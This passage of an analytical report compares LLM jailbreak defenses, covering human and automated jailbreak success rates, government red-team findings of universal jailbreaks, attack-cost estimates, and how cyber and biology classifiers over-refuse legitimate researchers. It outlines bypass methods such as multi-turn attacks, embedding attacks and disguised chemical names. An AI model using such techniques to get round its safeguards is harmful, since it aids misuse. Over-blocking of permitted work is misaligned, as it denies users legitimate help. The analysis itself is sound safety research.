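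*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It tested an open-source set of classifiers, which stopped every standard attack but only 29% of attempts by an attacker who adapted to it.

### People with a chat window

An ordinary user of a hosted model has no access to embeddings or probabilities. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which experienced testers had only a chat window and a choice of three settings for how random the replies were. They tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three testers worked on each request in turn, for at most 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, a human reviewer and an automated grader all judged it successful.

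All four defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B. DeRTa, included for comparison, is a form of refusal training that teaches a model to refuse even partway through an answer.

| Defense | Average of six automated attacks | At least one of the six worked | People | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 2.1% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
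| Cygnet | not tested | not tested | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |
| DeRTa | 28.1% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

Two of the automated attacks used the models' weights, yet people without the weights did far better. The automated tests were also a poor guide to which defense was stronger. Rerouting and latent adversarial training had the same average in those tests, but people broke latent adversarial training on many more requests. Cygnet, which no text attack had broken in its developers' tests, did worse than plain rerouting.

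Besides being skilled, the human attackers could send several messages. About 92% of their successes took more than one, whereas every automated attack had to work in a single message. Li and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two directly. Their group of human testers also changed, so part of the difference between two defenses may come from who attacked them.

The average time of 14 minutes can also mislead, because it covers only successful attempts and nobody could spend more than 30 minutes on any attempt. We can't tell from it how long the unbroken requests would have taken to break.

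A bigger gap is that nobody attacked the original Llama-3 under the same rules. DeRTa is the closest thing to a baseline, and rerouting did much better. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) does include the undefended model. It ran an automated multi-turn attack 20 times for each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the rerouted model, only slightly below the rate for the original Llama. The automated grader was sometimes too lenient, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm they worked.

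The two multi-turn tests found closely matching success rates for rerouting, and the second suggests that most of the protection disappears in a longer conversation. However, when Lu and colleagues added multi-turn examples to the training data, attack success fell and refusals of harmless requests rose.

Circuit breakers look much better when the attacker doesn't adapt to them. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) retrained Llama-2-7B with circuit breakers and attacked it with a program that mass-produces text to add to a prompt. The attack succeeded on 10 of 520 harmful requests.

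| Test of circuit breakers | Attacker's access | Effort per request | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AmpleGCG-Plus* | Prompts | Many automatically generated prompts | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Chat window | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | 51.7% |
| *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* | Chat | 20 automated conversations, each counted separately | 54.2% |
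| Nasr and colleagues | Prompts and output probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts | 100% |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Input embeddings | 20 answers | 100% |

The testers' comments also bear on over-refusal. One told Li and colleagues that the rerouted model could produce gibberish in response to a harmless question, such as what doctors do, once its answer mentioned disease. Testers then had to restart the conversation. Another tester found all the defended models too cautious and would have looked for a different product. These were voluntary remarks from people who spent their days asking for harmful content, so they are weaker evidence than a measured refusal rate. But they suggest that the defenses made the models somewhat less useful without keeping skilled attackers out.

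### Outside tests of guarded systems

Companies rarely release their classifiers, so most outside evidence about them comes from testers the companies invite. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably got answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

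In the table, effort is the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, or the estimated cost to an attacker.

| Tester | System | Subject | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Leading system, unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Yes |
| UK AISI | Leading system tested six months later, unnamed | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Yes |
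| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 (xAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Chemical, biological or cyberattacks | Under $300 | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Chemical, biological or cyberattacks | Up to about $14,000 | None found |

The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour one required the testers to develop something new. UK AISI links the improvement to better refusal training, monitoring systems such as constitutional classifiers, and more effort by companies to find and fix jailbreaks. Because it doesn't name the two systems, we can't attribute the whole fortyfold increase to classifiers. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so the improvement probably didn't come from more capable models alone.

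In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes a similar case in which one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of its constitutional classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Developers can retrain a classifier in under an hour, but some weaknesses evidently lie in the system's design, and retraining doesn't fix those.

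UK AISI also believes it has developed the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. If programs can do this work, the money an attack takes may be a better measure of how hard a system is to break than hours of human effort, which become a poor one.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of a successful attack on four leading models under identical conditions. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models, and the lowest is $24, for Grok in its weakest subject.

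When testers break a model for $300, they show that $300 is enough, though someone else might do it for less. Failing to break a model shows only that the attacks they tried didn't work. There may be a cheaper attack they didn't think of, so the $14,000 at the other end of this ranking isn't a guaranteed minimum price.

UK AISI's results suggest that this is a practical worry. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version. Penligent, a security company, writes on its blog that UK AISI again found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI reportedly fixed the ones it knew about, and the testers expected to find more like them.

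A few hours of expert time would normally cost much less than $14,000. But both results could be right, because OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks by launch, and government testers can have far more help than an outsider. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so the testers could examine others separately. An ordinary attacker would have none of this help and would probably need much longer. UK AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like its 7-hour one.

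### Two standards of robustness

Part of the disagreement comes from using "robust" in two ways. It can mean that no bypass exists, or that a bypass is hard to find and use.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much computing power an attack needs and ask only whether one exists. They acknowledge that encryption also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day doesn't offer that kind of security.

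None of the three defenses meets this first standard. Circuit breakers fail it completely under two kinds of attack, and people using a chat window got past latent adversarial training on three quarters of requests. Constitutional classifiers failed it in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration and again in government tests. For Anthropic's 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues report no jailbreak that got highly detailed answers to every question, though one may exist.

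How well a defense meets the second standard depends on who is attacking and what access they have. All three defenses make jailbreaking much harder for someone who copies known single-message attacks, but they differ in how well they resist more capable attackers. Three common replies to the failed tests also apply better to some of the defenses than to others.

Users of a hosted model can't access its embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call such access unrealistic for private models and mainly relevant to open ones, so their result doesn't apply to a company that keeps its weights private. The human tests still apply there because they needed only a chat window. All three defenses are easy to bypass when a model's weights are public, since anyone can attack its embeddings, remove its trained refusals with little effort or, as UK AISI notes, turn off a separate monitor.

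Another reply is that getting one harmful answer isn't the same as finding a universal jailbreak, which the human tests of rerouting and latent adversarial training didn't look for. If success on each request were independent, a person who broke rerouting on 51.7% of requests would have about a 0.14% chance of getting through ten in a row. For latent adversarial training, the chance would be about 6%.

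This protects rerouting less than it appears to, because successes aren't independent and a patient attacker could spend more than 30 minutes on the hard questions. More seriously, the automated attack by Nasr and colleagues worked on every request. It may have needed a different prompt each time, but a program that can find a working prompt for any question serves much the same purpose as a universal jailbreak. The quality of the answers remains uncertain, because HarmBench's grader checks whether an answer is harmful, which is a lower bar than whether a non-expert could follow it through a long technical process.

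The reply is stronger for constitutional classifiers, because their testers looked for universal jailbreaks and demanded detailed answers. Outside experts took hours to find one, and contestants in Anthropic's programs often took days.

Defenders also argue that the many hours experts need to find a bypass will still deter most people. But others can copy a bypass once it is published, as UK AISI did in its 10-minute success, so the deterrent effect depends on how quickly the operator can block the bypass.

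Suppose an operator closes each jailbreak three days after an attacker first uses it, and the attacker needs a month of access, so they have to find ten jailbreaks. That takes 500 hours of expert work if each jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, but less than two hours if each takes 10 minutes. If the operator never notices the attacks, the attacker needs only one jailbreak for the whole month, however long it takes to find.

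By this measure, constitutional classifiers on a hosted service meet the second standard for the subjects they guard, provided the company watches for attacks and repairs the system. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training don't meet it against skilled people, whose successful attacks usually took no more than about 15 minutes. To close a gap in either of these defenses, the company would also have to retrain the chat model itself.

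UK AISI argues that even an imperfect delay has value. Strong defenses on the leading systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. The benefit is temporary because other developers will eventually build equally capable models more cheaply, and attackers can then switch to those with weak safeguards or none.

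## How the breadth of the forbidden subject changes the cost

On the intermediate view, Anthropic's low refusal rates are real but depend largely on a short list of forbidden subjects, because few people ask a chatbot about weapons. A defense against harm in general has to classify common questions about medicines, crime, locks and software, many of which resemble harmful ones.

### Who gets the refusals

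Let s be the share of harmless requests that are on or near the forbidden subject, and r the refusal rate among them. If the classifier never flags anything else, then

average refusal rate = s × r.

The numbers here are illustrative, except for the 0.05% of production traffic that the 2026 system flagged. Suppose that 1% of users do legitimate work in biology or chemistry, that they send 1% of all requests, and that all the blocked requests are theirs. Then r is 0.05% divided by 1%, or 5%. A user who sent 20 requests in a day would have about a 64% chance of at least one block. If only a quarter of these users' requests were technical, and all the blocked requests were among those, the system would block one technical request in five.

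A longer forbidden list also affects robustness. Suppose an operator will accept an average refusal rate of 0.05% and uses the better of the hypothetical filters, which scores attacks 3 standard deviations above harmless requests on the same subject.

| Share of requests near a forbidden subject | Refusals the operator can afford there | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 25% |
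| 20% | 0.25% | 42% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three cases, but with a longer list the operator has to run it more leniently. To get attack success back to 9% with the longest list, the operator would have to refuse 1% of all requests, 20 times the original limit.

A company would have to count blocks by subject and by account to show how concentrated they are. The most useful figures would be the block rate on harmless technical requests and the share of all blocks that falls on the most-blocked 1% of accounts. People would also have to read a sample of the blocked requests to exclude those that were harmful. Even then, the count could be too low, because a biologist who keeps getting blocked may take her questions elsewhere. Existing evidence suggests that blocks are concentrated, since the 2025 classifiers blocked about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions and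 the 2026 probe flags scientific requests more often than separate classifiers do.

### Narrow defenses that still failed

A defense limited to one subject can be strict without refusing many more harmless requests, but none of these defenses has stopped every jailbreak. People still found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons demonstration and for the two-stage version of its 2026 system, which covers only weapons.

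Shortening the list of forbidden subjects doesn't reduce the number of ways attackers can disguise each one. Anthropic's testers, for example, got the model to use innocuous names for dangerous chemicals. A weapons classifier has to recognize its subject under every such disguise.

Circuit breakers trained on one subject have had a much easier test. Zou and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model only on chemical and biological examples, and it stopped nearly all attacks in that category, but those attacks were standard, not adaptive.

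### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a harder test of the intermediate view because the forbidden subject is close to ordinary programming. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that building cyber safeguards that were both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge", and that to its knowledge no developer had done so. Days later it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model for general use, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

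Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories. "Dual use" work can help either attackers or defenders, and penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
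| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic says that legitimate and criminal work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and with what authorization. A professional and a criminal might therefore send the same request. When they do, d in the bell-curve formula is zero and the attack success rate is 1 − b, so a classifier that blocks 90% of the criminals must also block 90% of the professionals. Better training can't fix this unless something else in the conversation reveals who is asking.

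Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it calls these a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were never very dangerous. The company openly accepts more refusals of harmless requests in return for more protection.

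Researchers at Amazon got past this boundary almost at once. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. More than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). After learning of the researchers' findings, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July.

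Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only the safety margin, because several older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. This increase suggests that forbidden requests in this subject closely resemble ordinary ones.

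The average flag rate was also no longer tiny. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the weapons-only system's rate of 0.05% of queries, but if each session contained ten queries and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.5% of queries, or ten times that rate. Because 5% is an upper limit, the true figure could be much lower. The comparison fits the intermediate view, but the longer forbidden list is only part of the explanation, because Anthropic had also widened the margin.

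Refusal training has the same problem. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, that on cyber tests in the company's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

### What happens to a flagged request

When a classifier flags a request to Fable in Anthropic's apps, the user gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8 for every subject. When a harmless request is flagged, the user therefore usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer. So the fallback rate, the share of requests passed to the second model, is a poor substitute for a benign refusal rate, because the harm depends on how much worse that model is at the task.

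*Claude Mythos 5.2* and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6%, and it attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. That average loss is only 0.7 percentage points, but it is a poor guide to the loss for a virologist whose whole project falls within a blocked subject.

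Fallbacks still caused complaints. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions to an older model. A safeguard separate from those for cybersecurity and biology was at first hidden from users. In an apology that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible. A low false-alarm rate can evidently depend on attackers and users not knowing that a safeguard exists.

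OpenAI both reroutes and refuses requests. Its coding tool, Codex, may send requests that look like cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2, including legitimate work that the detector mistakes for something riskier, according to OpenAI's page *Cyber Safety*. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI says it protects against cyber misuse with refusal training, classifiers, and later detection of abuse. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and for Astra it worked more on the model's own refusals. Published false-alarm rates for these safeguards are hard to find.

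OpenAI's 2025 system for biology first used a fast classifier to check only whether a conversation concerned biology. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a classifier that needed more compute then examined the biology conversations, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's system looks for jailbreak attempts directly. If a topic filter works well, nearly all false alarms must affect people who ask about biology. The design alone would then almost guarantee a low average false-alarm rate across all users.

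### Better classifiers or a shorter list?

Anthropic reduced refusals in biology by changing what its classifier forbids. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

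Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist might therefore have noticed little change even though the average fell by 85%.

Some of the reduction probably reflects a better classifier, as Anthropic claims, but some of it comes from no longer forbidding most of biology. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to publish attack success rates for the old and new classifiers on content that both forbid. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

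The overlap between harmful and legitimate work also limits how much better rules can help. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can learn to allow questions about taking captopril, but it is much harder to allow research into similar new drugs while blocking someone who wants the toxin.

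Anthropic also varies the strictness of its classifiers with the model's abilities. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that the company expected the safeguards on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs. The screening has the same two-stage design as the 2026 weapons system, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust. The lower rate of interventions is weak evidence that the classifier is more accurate, because Anthropic chose to allow more.

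For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones. Critical is the highest of five levels on the draft scale Anthropic proposed in July, based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find.

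The most recent figures are for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two subjects account for all the blocks, these percentages imply that roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. This fits the intermediate view, given how close cybersecurity is to everyday programming.

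Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is true, and Anthropic forbids the same things as before, the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, even in a subject where the two overlap heavily. This would support the developers' case better than a low average on weapons alone. But the claim of equal robustness is Anthropic's own, and a security researcher can't work out from a relative drop of 55% how often Fable 5.2 will block her.

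### Access for vetted users

Both companies also relax their safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, all with less restrictive classifiers, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). A similar program covers life scientists. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations with beneficial projects in either field to apply for access to Mythos.

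OpenAI announced its own pilot in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also trained a version of GPT-5.4 to be more permissive about cybersecurity work. The newest model for vetted users is *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November.

A vetting program can improve a service's tradeoff between refusing legitimate users and letting criminals through, even though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Suppose professionals and criminals send identical requests, and the service refuses everyone it hasn't vetted. If, to use invented numbers, 70% of professionals pass the check and 1% of criminals get in with false papers or stolen accounts, the service refuses 30% of professionals. A classifier that judged only the text and refused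 the same share of professionals would let 70% of criminals through.

By this measure, vetting is an outward move because it allows fewer successful attacks at the same refusal rate. The improvement comes from information about the user that the text doesn't contain, so it isn't evidence that classifiers can separate harmful from harmless requests. Vetting also doesn't help students, hobbyists and independent researchers who can't or won't apply. A fair account of the whole service would count the refusals these people get and any misuse by people who passed the check.

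Vetted access has its own drawbacks. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements and more monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak is OpenAI's program for security professionals, and its Red tier is for offensive testing. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that high-risk tools in that tier work only from approved internet addresses. These controls make a stolen account less useful to an attacker.

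Another approach is to limit what users can receive. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a defined product, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. Customers can have their code scanned without being able to prompt the model for an exploit. This gives defenders some of the model's benefit without relying on a classifier to infer their intentions, but only for tasks that have such a tool.

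The Vanguard USA, citing a TechCrunch report, writes that some security researchers inside the programs still object to the restrictions on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.
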